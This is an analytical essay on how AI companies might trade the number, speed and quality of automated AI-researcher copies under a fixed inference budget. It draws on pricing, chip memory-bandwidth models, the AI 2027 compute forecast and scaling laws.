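# Quality, quantity and speed tradeoffs in sizing populations of automated AI researchers

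## Copies, speed and quality: three ways to spend inference compute

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of human AI researchers: proposing changes to training methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Several forecasters have built quantitative models of how much faster AI would improve once a company had fully automated this work. Their results depend heavily on how many automated researchers the company has and how capable they are. Because the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, it has to trade one against the other. It can run a few copies of its best model or many copies of a model that needs less compute. It can also make either model work faster, but then it can run fewer copies.

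AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a million output tokens at $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, $10 for the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 and $0.50 for the small Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode, which according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs $80 per million output tokens. Suppose a company has just enough money to keep 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 writing continuously at ordinary speed. If the cheaper models wrote at that same speed, the money would pay for any one row of this table.

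| Model | Price per million output tokens | Speed of each copy | Copies for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $40 | 1× | 1,000 |
| Fable 5.2, fast mode | $80 | 2.5× | 200 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 1× | 4,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | 1× | 80,000 |

One fast copy costs as much as five ordinary ones, because it writes 2.5 times as many tokens and each token costs twice as much. Together, the 200 fast copies write half as much as the 1,000 ordinary ones. The figure of 80,000 Haiku copies holds only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. For longer prompts, the price is five times higher, so the same budget pays for only 16,000 copies. OpenAI's prices follow a similar pattern, at $50 for GPT-6 Astra, $10 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, with faster service at double the price. A company can also combine these options. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of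 subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A lead copy could leave routine work to cheaper models.

Prices only loosely reflect the computing power used. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool Claude Code lists fast-mode prices of $150 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7 and $50 for its successor, Opus 4.8. Pricing policy probably explains much of this threefold drop. A company that runs its own models for its own research uses its chips instead of paying these prices, so the forecasting models also use chips as their unit.

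### The budget

A *copy* is one running instance of a model doing research work, and the number of copies is the headcount. Headcount is far easier to expand with AI than with people. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer may train a frontier model (its most capable model) on tens of thousands of chips, but each running instance needs only a few dozen. Once the model is trained, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of copies that can run.

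*Serial speed* is how fast one copy thinks and works. Forecasters state it in tokens per second or as a multiple of human speed, and the multiple often includes more than how fast the model writes. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that AI researchers will work at about 50 times human speed around the time that they can fully automate AI research. This estimate combines a factor of 5 from direct speed, 3 from working all hours without getting tired, 2 from better coordination, and 2 from varying the compute per step or swapping in a cheaper, faster model. These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down. The speed estimate therefore already includes some choice about which model to run.

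*Quality* is how good one copy's research is when speed and the number of copies stay the same. A company can change speed without changing quality. For example, Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes the service as the same model on a faster configuration, with no change in intelligence.

The computing power that a company spends on running its models is *inference compute*. Research also consumes *experiment compute*, the computing power that goes into testing ideas, mostly by training and evaluating trial models. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that by late 2027 a leading company would devote 6% of its computing power to running AI researchers and 35% to their experiments. Only the first of those slices pays for the workforce, and it obeys a simple identity:

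**copies × tokens per second per copy × compute per token = inference budget**

Compute per token is the chip time that one token takes up. It rises with the size of the model, because the chips have to load and multiply more parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) for every token. It also rises with serial speed. Each token requires the same arithmetic at any speed, but chips do it most efficiently when they serve many copies at once, which slows each copy down.

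Dean calculates both ends of the tradeoff between copies and speed for 1,000 of the specialised inference chips that a leading company might have in 2027, running a model of 10 trillion parameters. With as many copies as fit in memory, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. With the model spread over more chips and far fewer copies on each, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. If compute per token were constant, making each copy 30 times faster would leave about 14,700 copies rather than 1,000. Total output instead falls from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, so each token takes almost 15 times as much compute.

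### From a workforce to a pace of progress

The identity gives the amount of thinking a budget allows. To forecast progress, we also need a model of what that thinking achieves, and most forecasters adapt one from economists' models of how research drives growth. In the adapted models, cognitive labour and experiment compute produce better software, where "software" covers every source of AI progress other than more computing power, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the tools and prompts around a model. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same inputs later produce a smaller proportional gain.

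Davidson and Houlden write this down compactly in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates progress after AI has taken over all AI research. Leaving aside constants of scale, their equation is:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = a\,\left(L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software, $S$. On the right, $L$ is cognitive labour, $C$ is experiment compute and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is the labour share, which sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ is the parallel penalty, which is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. The last term represents ideas getting harder to find, and a larger $\beta$ means that each advance slows the next one more.

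While humans do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it, $L$ depends on $S$, because better software lets the same chips support a larger or more able workforce, which then improves the software again. Davidson and Houlden set $L$ proportional to $S$ and hold computing power constant to isolate this feedback loop. Each doubling of software then has two opposite effects on the growth rate. On their median values ($\alpha$ = 0.5, $\lambda$ = 0.6, $\beta$ = 0.25), new ideas getting harder to find cuts it by about 16%, and the doubled workforce raises it by about 23%. Together these make growth about 3.5% faster. Progress accelerates if the ratio $\lambda\alpha/\beta$, which forecasters call the returns to software research or $r$, is above 1, and slows if it is below 1. Since the two effects nearly cancel at these values, the result depends heavily on how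 much extra workforce one assumes each software improvement provides.

Other forecasters have extended or simplified this basic model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters. It separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, and also tracks growth in computing power. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses only 8 parameters.

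Forecasters commonly track AI capability with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains with ten times as much compute, and its algorithms need a tenth as much for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two *orders of magnitude* (OOMs, or factors of ten). Forethought puts recent growth at roughly tenfold a year and Greenblatt at about fifteenfold.

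Effective compute is a single number, but a company can use an improvement in algorithms in three ways. It can run more copies of the old model on the same hardware, run each copy faster, or train a better model. Greenblatt's essay tries to estimate what mix of these a tenfold gain would produce. It gives two reasons why even a company in a hurry wouldn't put everything into quality. Some research tasks benefit from more workers but gain little from extra intelligence. And a company that wants several new generations of AI within a year has to keep each training run short, which favours smaller and faster models.

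### The exchange rate between quality and headcount

Choosing between the rows of the price table requires some way to compare better researchers with more of them. The *exchange rate* does this. It is the number by which a company would have to multiply its headcount to speed up research as much as a given gain in quality would, while serial speed and experiment compute stay the same. If $P(N, q)$ is the pace of research with $N$ copies of quality $q$, the exchange rate $X$ for moving up to a better quality $q'$ is the solution of

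$$P(XN,\,q) = P(N,\,q').$$

If running ten times as many copies would double the pace of research, and switching to a better model with the same number of copies would also double it, the exchange rate between the two models is 10. The better model is then worth running if each copy costs less than ten times as much. At the prices above, 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 beat 80,000 copies of Haiku 5.5 only if the exchange rate between those models is above 80. They beat 4,000 copies of Sonnet 5.5 only if the exchange rate between Fable and Sonnet is above 4.

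The exchange rate between model quality and number of copies depends on how much the copies get in each other's way, as well as on the models. If doubling the pace of research took a hundred times as many copies, a better model that doubled the pace without adding copies would be worth that hundredfold increase. So a forecaster who is pessimistic about large teams is, often without saying so, optimistic about the relative value of quality. If a problem is wholly beyond the weaker model, the rate is infinite, because no number of copies can solve it.

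Forecasters seldom state $X$, but they all have to assume a value for it. A forecaster who counts copies and ignores that newer ones are better has set $X$ to 1, and one who measures the whole workforce with a single number has to decide how much a gain in quality adds to that number. In Davidson and Houlden's model, software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many parallel copies, and they count a gain in capability as the number of doublings of copies that would have been equally useful. They say this conversion rests on "speculative assumptions". They make a similar comparison among humans, judging the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

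The compute forecast for AI 2027 contains no such conversion, but its numbers imply that quality matters a great deal. Between the second and third quarters of 2027, Dean has the AI workforce grow from 400,000 copies at 290 tokens per second to 500,000 at 360, which raises total token output by about 55%. Experiment compute grows by about 78%. Over the same months, the copies improve from superhuman coders to researchers who match the best humans, and the multiplier on the pace of AI research rises from 10 to 50. Even if research sped up in full proportion to labour and experiments together, with no penalty for crowding, those two increases would less than double the pace. The remaining gain, nearly threefold, can only come from quality in this scenario. Matching it with extra copies would take many times as many, and even more once the copies began to crowd each other.

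An exchange rate also remains when quality is kept as a separate variable. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour helps a company run experiments faster, and better research taste makes each experiment yield more, so one can still ask how much extra coding labour would match a given gain in taste. The AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less as the shortage of experiment compute begins to limit progress. The coding labour needed to match the same gain in taste therefore keeps rising, until no amount would be enough.

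## How hardware trades the number of copies against their speed

A company with one model and a fixed set of chips can only choose between running more copies and running faster ones. Faster copies use more chip time per token, mainly because of how chips read memory.

### Why fast copies use more chip time per token

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters, or weights, from memory. They must also read the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a copy's context so that the model needn't recompute them. All copies use the same weights, so the chips can read them once and write the next token for a batch of hundreds of copies together. But each copy has its own KV cache, so every extra copy adds to the data the chips must read.

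Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and a single copy could write at most 1,150 tokens per second. Reading the KV cache for a copy with 8,500 tokens of context adds only half a microsecond. With 800 such copies in the batch, each could still write about 790 tokens per second, which is less than a third slower than a single copy running alone.

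Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the whole tradeoff. Simplified, the time to write one token is:

$$t = \max\left(\frac{W + bK}{kM},\ \frac{bA}{kF}\right) + d$$

Here $W$ is the size of the weights, $K$ the size of one copy's KV cache, $b$ the number of copies in the batch and $k$ the number of chips that share the model. Each chip reads memory at rate $M$ and does arithmetic at rate $F$, and $A$ is the arithmetic one token needs. The last term, $d$, is the delay while chips exchange results. Each copy's speed is $1/t$, and the group's total output is $b/t$.

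A bigger batch shares each read of $W$ among more copies. Reiner Pope, head of the chip startup MatX, says in a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much. Batching stops helping when arithmetic takes longer than reading. For Kimi on this rack, Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 copies, counting prompt processing. Beyond that point, adding a copy slows down all the others and doesn't increase total output. This is why Pope expects that a "slow mode" would save customers little.

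Longer contexts also reduce the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that all GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second in reply to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to prompts of 128,000. Part of this fortyfold drop comes from processing each long prompt from scratch, which coding agents mostly avoid by reusing their caches. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that over 95% of cache lookups succeed in AgentX, their benchmark of coding-agent sessions. A research agent would probably resemble a coding agent more than a chatbot.

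The other way to speed up a copy is to split the model over more chips (a larger $k$), which gives it their combined memory bandwidth. Erdil notes that if chips could exchange results instantly, a company could keep quadrupling speed for each doubling of the cost per token indefinitely. But a model's layers run one after another, and chips that share a layer typically have to exchange results four times before the next layer can start. On Nvidia's H100 chips, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however little data it involves. Adding chips doesn't change the number of exchanges but makes each one slower, so past some point a larger group of chips runs even a single copy more slowly. Erdil calculates that the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reaches its top speed, 122 tokens per second, on 48 H100s.

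Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi's predecessor and found that these delays add a fixed time of about 5 milliseconds, nearly six times the ideal time for reading Kimi's weights. A lone copy therefore runs far below 1,150 tokens per second, and cutting the batch from hundreds of copies to one gains much less speed than the memory calculation implies.

Companies get some of the speed back with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step and keeps those that pass. The method preserves the large model's output probabilities, so quality doesn't drop. Erdil estimates that, at typical acceptance rates, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token.

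### The tradeoff in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean applies the memory part of this calculation to a projected 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. This is a very large "chip", since a whole rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The model's 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. After setting aside memory for the parameters and other uses, Dean has 11 terabytes left on each chip for KV caches, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each.

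| On 1,000 chips | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Memory read for each step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Speed of each copy | 45 tokens/s | 1,350 tokens/s |
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total output | 19.8 million tokens/s | 1.35 million tokens/s |

Each token takes almost 15 times as much chip time at the fast end because the chips must read more memory to produce it. Dividing the memory read by the size of the batch gives about 36 gigabytes per token for a slow copy, with 25 for its own cache and 11 for its share of the weights. A fast copy's token requires about 530 gigabytes, because only ten copies share the same 5 terabytes of weights. Dean assumes that the links between chips are fast enough to cause no delay, so the whole loss in this calculation comes from sharing the weights among fewer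 copies.

That assumption makes the fast extreme doubtful. Dean's model has 250 layers, so four exchanges per layer means 1,000 per token. At the H100's minimum of 6.8 microseconds each, the exchanges alone would take 6.8 milliseconds, limiting each copy to under 150 tokens per second. Reaching 1,350 would require much quicker exchanges, speculative decoding that accepts many tokens at a time, or a model with fewer layers. Custom chips might provide some of this, but Dean doesn't model it. He is "relatively confident" that communication limits wouldn't change the curve much, but Erdil's figures suggest they would change the fast end a great deal.

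Dean's figure for the slow extreme, 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, is also too optimistic because it ignores the limit on how much arithmetic the chips can do. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 19.8 million tokens per second with 10 trillion parameters takes 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dean's 1,000 chips have the processing power of 100,000 H100s, and if four-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit, their theoretical peak is exactly that rate. Epoch AI's fit to real runs found that chips achieved 65% of peak, at which Dean's chips could run about 290,000 copies at the same speed.

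Dean's KV cache assumption errs in the other direction. It implies 1.25 megabytes per token of context, while Kimi K2.6 needs about 33 kilobytes. Kimi is a much smaller model, but much of this nearly fortyfold gap comes from an attention mechanism that compresses the cache. If frontier models also compress theirs, arithmetic rather than memory will limit the number of slow copies.

For the scenario itself, Dean picks a point between the extremes for each quarter of 2027:

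| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Parameters | Copies | Tokens/s per copy | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

Dean writes that "we naively speculate" that the company will value extra copies and extra speed about equally. The forecast includes no calculation of which mix would produce the most research. Dean expects the preference to shift slightly towards speed in 2028, as extra copies bring diminishing returns. Copies and speed can both roughly double during 2027 because the company gets 2.5 times as many chips and its models shrink to a fifth of their size.

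At the first-quarter point, copies run five times as fast as at the slow extreme, and total output per chip is still 87% as high, because a group of ten chips can serve a large batch as well as a small one. At 75 copies per chip, 750 copies share one set of weights, and the group reads the weights and all the copies' caches in 3.3 milliseconds. That would allow about 300 tokens per second with no communication delay. Adding the H100's 6.8 milliseconds of delay cuts this to about 100, and speculative decoding might bring it back to about 200, close to Dean's 230. The chips' arithmetic throughput would still limit the company to about 225,000 copies at Dean's speed, if the chips reach 65% of their peak. The point that the scenario uses is therefore fairly realistic, even though both ends of the curve look too optimistic. Output per chip starts to fall steeply only at higher speeds, once batches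 get small.

### Measured speeds and fast-mode prices

Tests on real chips show a similar tradeoff, with a steeper drop in throughput as speed per user rises. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on the AgentX workload. Each Nvidia B300 chip handled 87,616 tokens per second when the required speed was 30 tokens per second per user, but only 4,418 when it was 200. These totals include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so only the ratios are comparable with Dean's figures.

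The table below compares them with the forecast and the prices of Anthropic's fast modes. The number of copies falls by the first factor times the second, assuming each copy keeps the same mix of reading and writing. For the fast modes, "total output" means the number of tokens a fixed budget buys.

| Comparison | Speed per copy rises by | Total output falls by | Copies fall by |
|---|---|---|---|
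| Dean, slow to fast extreme | 30× | 15× | 440× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 30 to 50 tokens/s | 1.7× | 1.2× | 2× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 30 to 200 tokens/s | 6.7× | 20× | 130× |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 15× |
| Opus 4.8 fast mode | 2.5× | 2× | 5× |

Going slower than 30 tokens per second adds almost no throughput, as expected from Pope's argument. The highest throughput SemiAnalysis measured at any speed was only 11% above the figure at 30. Throughput drops by a factor of six between 50 and 75 tokens per second, but by only 9% between 100 and 150. Hardware limits alone wouldn't produce such an uneven curve. The best serving software also changes between 50 and 75, so part of that sixfold drop probably reflects how well engineers have tuned each program for each speed.

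Anthropic launched its first fast mode on 7 February 2026 at six times the normal price of Opus 4.6 (Simon Willison, *Claude*, 2026). *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that any company can run the same model on the same chips at a different point on the curve, so Anthropic did not need the new hardware that some users inferred it had. With Opus 4.8, fast mode fell to twice the normal price, which *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* lists as $25 per million output tokens.

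The extra chip time needed for a fast token may be larger than the price premium suggests. If the standard price includes a large profit margin, a provider could use well over twice as much chip time per fast token and still make money at twice the price. The Opus 4.8 premium does suggest that a moderate speedup costs much less than the original sixfold price implied. Even so, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that, at launch, Anthropic recommended standard speed for long autonomous runs. Automated research would consist largely of such runs.

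Some benchmarks now also directly measure how many copies a system can run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and adds agents until the system misses its speed target. At 30 tokens per second per agent, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 4,100 per rack. That is more than nine times the 440 copies on one of Dean's rack-sized chips, but the model is less than a sixth the size, and NVIDIA's count includes agents waiting for tools to finish.

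The older H200 ran 1.4 agents per chip in the same test. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 configuration itself, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200, so better software may account for some of the gap. Still, other comparisons also favor newer hardware. Patel and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation at 40 tokens per second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116. For its next system, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt at 160 tokens per second.

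New chips have therefore made it easier to run copies at high speed, as well as adding capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast that measures the inference budget only by arithmetic performance, as H100-equivalents do, would miss much of this gain. Dean avoids the problem by converting the budget into memory bandwidth before counting copies.

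### What fast-memory chips change

Some chips keep the model in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is far faster than the stacked memory beside a normal AI chip but takes up much more space per byte. Dean lists the bandwidth of the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a silicon wafer, as 21,000 terabytes per second, about 5,800 times that of an H100. However, the WSE-3 holds only 44 gigabytes, half as much as an H100, and costs $2–3 million.

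With so much bandwidth, a small batch no longer wastes much time reading weights, and memory capacity becomes the constraint. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would need 114 of these wafers just to hold its weights, costing at least $228 million. One of the projected 2027 chips holds the same weights for $600,000 and has room for 440 copies. On Dean's assumptions about the KV cache, each further wafer would add room for one copy. A more compact cache would make room for many more copies per wafer, but would not reduce the initial cost of holding the weights.

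More memory bandwidth also speeds up copies less than proportionally, since it doesn't reduce the delays between chips. Groq's chips each have 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as Nvidia's H100. Yet in the 2024 data that Erdil examined, Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by 20% or less when contexts are short. It helps more with long contexts, where reading the KV cache takes most of the time. Fast-memory chips thus let a company run copies faster, but they suit a few urgent copies or a small model better than hundreds of thousands of copies of a very large one.

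### From tokens per second to human speed

Converting tokens per second into a multiple of human speed requires a figure for how fast humans think. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a human thinks at 10 words per second, or about 13 tokens per second by the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. The slow extreme of 45 tokens per second is a little over 3 times human speed, and the fast extreme is about 100 times. The quarterly points for 2027 range from 17 to 32 times.

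The summary of Dean's forecast is more optimistic than these points. It predicts a million copies working at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, which would require about 670 tokens per second per copy. The quarterly table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. The summary implies about 2.6 times as much total output, and the forecast doesn't explain the difference.

These multiples depend as much on the assumption that humans think at 10 words per second as on the hardware. People speak at around 2.5 words per second, so using speech as the measure of human thought would make all of the multiples four times as high. A word of human thought and a word written by a model also may not accomplish the same amount. If a copy writes three times as many words to solve the same problem, it is effectively only a third as fast.

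A copy also spends time waiting. In the AgentPerf benchmark, the median tool call takes one second. Suppose a copy writes 300 tokens and then waits one second for a tool. The cycle takes 7.7 seconds at 45 tokens per second and 1.2 seconds at 1,350. Writing 30 times as fast makes this copy only about 6 times as fast overall, and the company would have given up more than 99% of its copies for that gain. Waiting for a training experiment to finish would reduce the gain much further.

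In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt's figure of 50 times human speed resembles the one in Dean's summary, but only a factor of 5 comes from direct speed. The rest comes from working all 168 hours of the week instead of about 56, coordinating better, and varying the compute per step or switching to a cheaper, faster model.

Before rounding, those other factors multiply to 12, and none of them involves serving the same model faster. On Dean's conversion, the factor of 5 for direct speed requires about 67 tokens per second, barely above the roughly 61 that Build Fast with AI gives for Opus 4.7 at standard speed in 2026. Greenblatt's 50 is therefore compatible with running large batches near the cheap end of the curve, while Dean's 50 requires ten times the token speed. A forecaster who treated Greenblatt's figure as a serving speed would assume faster serving than the estimate needs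 and predict far too few copies.

The other factors need separate accounting. Working all hours uses chips, but the number of copies already refers to copies that run continuously, so this factor requires no extra chips. Coordination is a property of the team, and an estimate that also includes a separate allowance for AI copies getting in each other's way less than humans do could count the same advantage twice. Switching models changes quality as well as speed. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) recommends that programmers use GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which writes over 1,000 tokens per second, for simple edits and the larger GPT-5.5 for complex reasoning. A company that divided its AI researchers' work this way would gain speed only on the tasks the smaller model can handle.

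## How many cheaper copies one frontier copy costs

At the list prices above, one copy of Fable 5.2 costs as much as four copies of Sonnet 5.5 or 80 of Haiku 5.5. Those prices include profit margins, and the ratios don't show how much less capable the cheaper models are. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, give a first estimate of the capability gap.

### The gap that scaling laws predict

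A model with a tenth of the parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the best way to use a larger $C$ is to increase $N$ and $D$ in the same proportion, keeping about 20 tokens per parameter. Model size then grows with the square root of training compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10²³ operations. At the same ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would train on 140 billion tokens using about 6 × 10²¹ operations. It would cost a tenth as much to run but have only a hundredth of the training compute.

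If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, a smaller model with a hundredth of the frontier model's effective compute is two years behind. At Greenblatt's figure of fifteenfold a year, it is about 20 months behind.

This baseline understates how capable small models can be, because the compute-optimal recipe leaves out the cost of running a model after training. A company that plans to run hundreds of thousands of copies can justify training a small model for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times the compute-optimal amount.

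The same line of research provides a formula for what longer training achieves. It predicts a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.35}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.35}}$$

$E$ is the error that even a perfect model would make, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated somewhat different exponents. The value of 0.35 is close to both of those that Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) obtained when they refitted the data in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Applied to a model a tenth the size of a compute-optimal frontier model, the formula gives these gaps:

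| How the company trains the small model | Training tokens, relative to frontier | Training compute, relative to frontier | Matches a compute-optimal model with | Lag at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal recipe | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/100 of the frontier's training compute | 24 months |
| On the frontier model's data | 1 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 14 months |
| With the frontier model's training compute | 10 | 1 | 1/5 | 9 months |

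Even with unlimited data, the small model would only match one trained with about half of the frontier model's training compute. The last row may also be impractical, since it requires ten times as much good data as the frontier model used. And if the company trains its frontier model for longer than the recipe recommends, as most probably do, the gap in the second row is wider than the one calculated from the formula.

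Forecasters were working with this tradeoff by 2023. In Davidson's takeoff model, from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a developer whose model had too little training for a task could compensate with more runtime compute, up to a limit. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) then estimated for Epoch AI, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, that longer training alone could cut the compute needed to run a model about fivefold at the same performance, using roughly 15 times the training compute. The formula above gives a similar answer, about 11 times the training compute for the same saving. Both studies predate the reasoning models that now do most agent work.

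Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, narrows the gap further. The small model learns more per token from these outputs than from ordinary text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model. One was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and solved 47% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its much larger model R1, and solved 73%. R1 itself solved 80%. Distillation can only start once the large model exists, so the small model comes out somewhat later.

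A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token, which weakens the link between its size and its running cost. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so a token takes about as much arithmetic as on an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model. Sparsity increases the number of cheaper copies that one frontier copy costs only if the cheaper model is sparser than the frontier model. If both are equally sparse, the ratio between their running costs stays the same. The chips must also hold all the parameters in memory, which reduces the saving when batches are small.

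### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI estimates on its *Economic impact of AI* page that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The calculation starts from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. They define an agent as one continuously running session, which is the same as a copy here. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, they take the number of agents per chip from serving benchmarks. Outsiders can't run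 those benchmarks on closed frontier models, so the frontier range apparently relies on the other input Epoch AI lists, the cost of an hour of agent work.

One frontier copy takes as much chip time as 11 to 58 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Errors in the hardware forecast don't affect this ratio, because both counts use the same chips. NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 would put the total supply at about 33 million chips, each running between one and five frontier agents. If the frontier range relies on prices, profit margins would make frontier copies appear to use more chip time than they do, and the true ratio would be nearer the low end.

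These are worldwide totals, and a single company's research department would get a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Suppose one company had a tenth of the chips and, as Dean assumes, used 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. It could run between 200,000 and 1 million frontier copies, or about 11 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dean worked from chip specifications and an assumed model size but reached similar figures. The summary forecast of about 1 million copies by the end of 2027 is at the top of the frontier range, and the 600,000 in the quarterly table is near the middle.

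Li and Bye also convert agents into full-time employees based on working hours. Because an agent works 168 hours a week, they equate 33–171 million agents with about 140–700 million employees, and 1.9 billion agents with 8 billion. The comparison does not adjust for how fast the agents work, and it counts an hour from DeepSeek V4 Pro the same as an hour from a frontier model.

### How far behind a model ten times cheaper is

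Price trends are a check on the lag that scaling laws predict. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

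If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of $f$ each year, and frontier models cost the same to run from one year to the next, then a model $r$ times cheaper than the frontier matches the frontier of

$$12 \times \frac{\log r}{\log f}\ \text{months}$$

earlier. For a model ten times cheaper, at 13-fold a year, this comes to about 11 months. That is less than half of the compute-optimal baseline and close to what the formula predicts for small models with long training.

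A lag in months also corresponds to a gap in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, an eleven-month lag is a gap of about 13 points. For comparison, o3 scored about 10 points above o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

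The price of a given level doesn't fall at a steady rate, though. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly between those points, a tenfold drop takes about seven months. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for new capabilities before competition removes it. A company that runs its own models doesn't pay that premium, so seven months is probably too short a lag for automated research.

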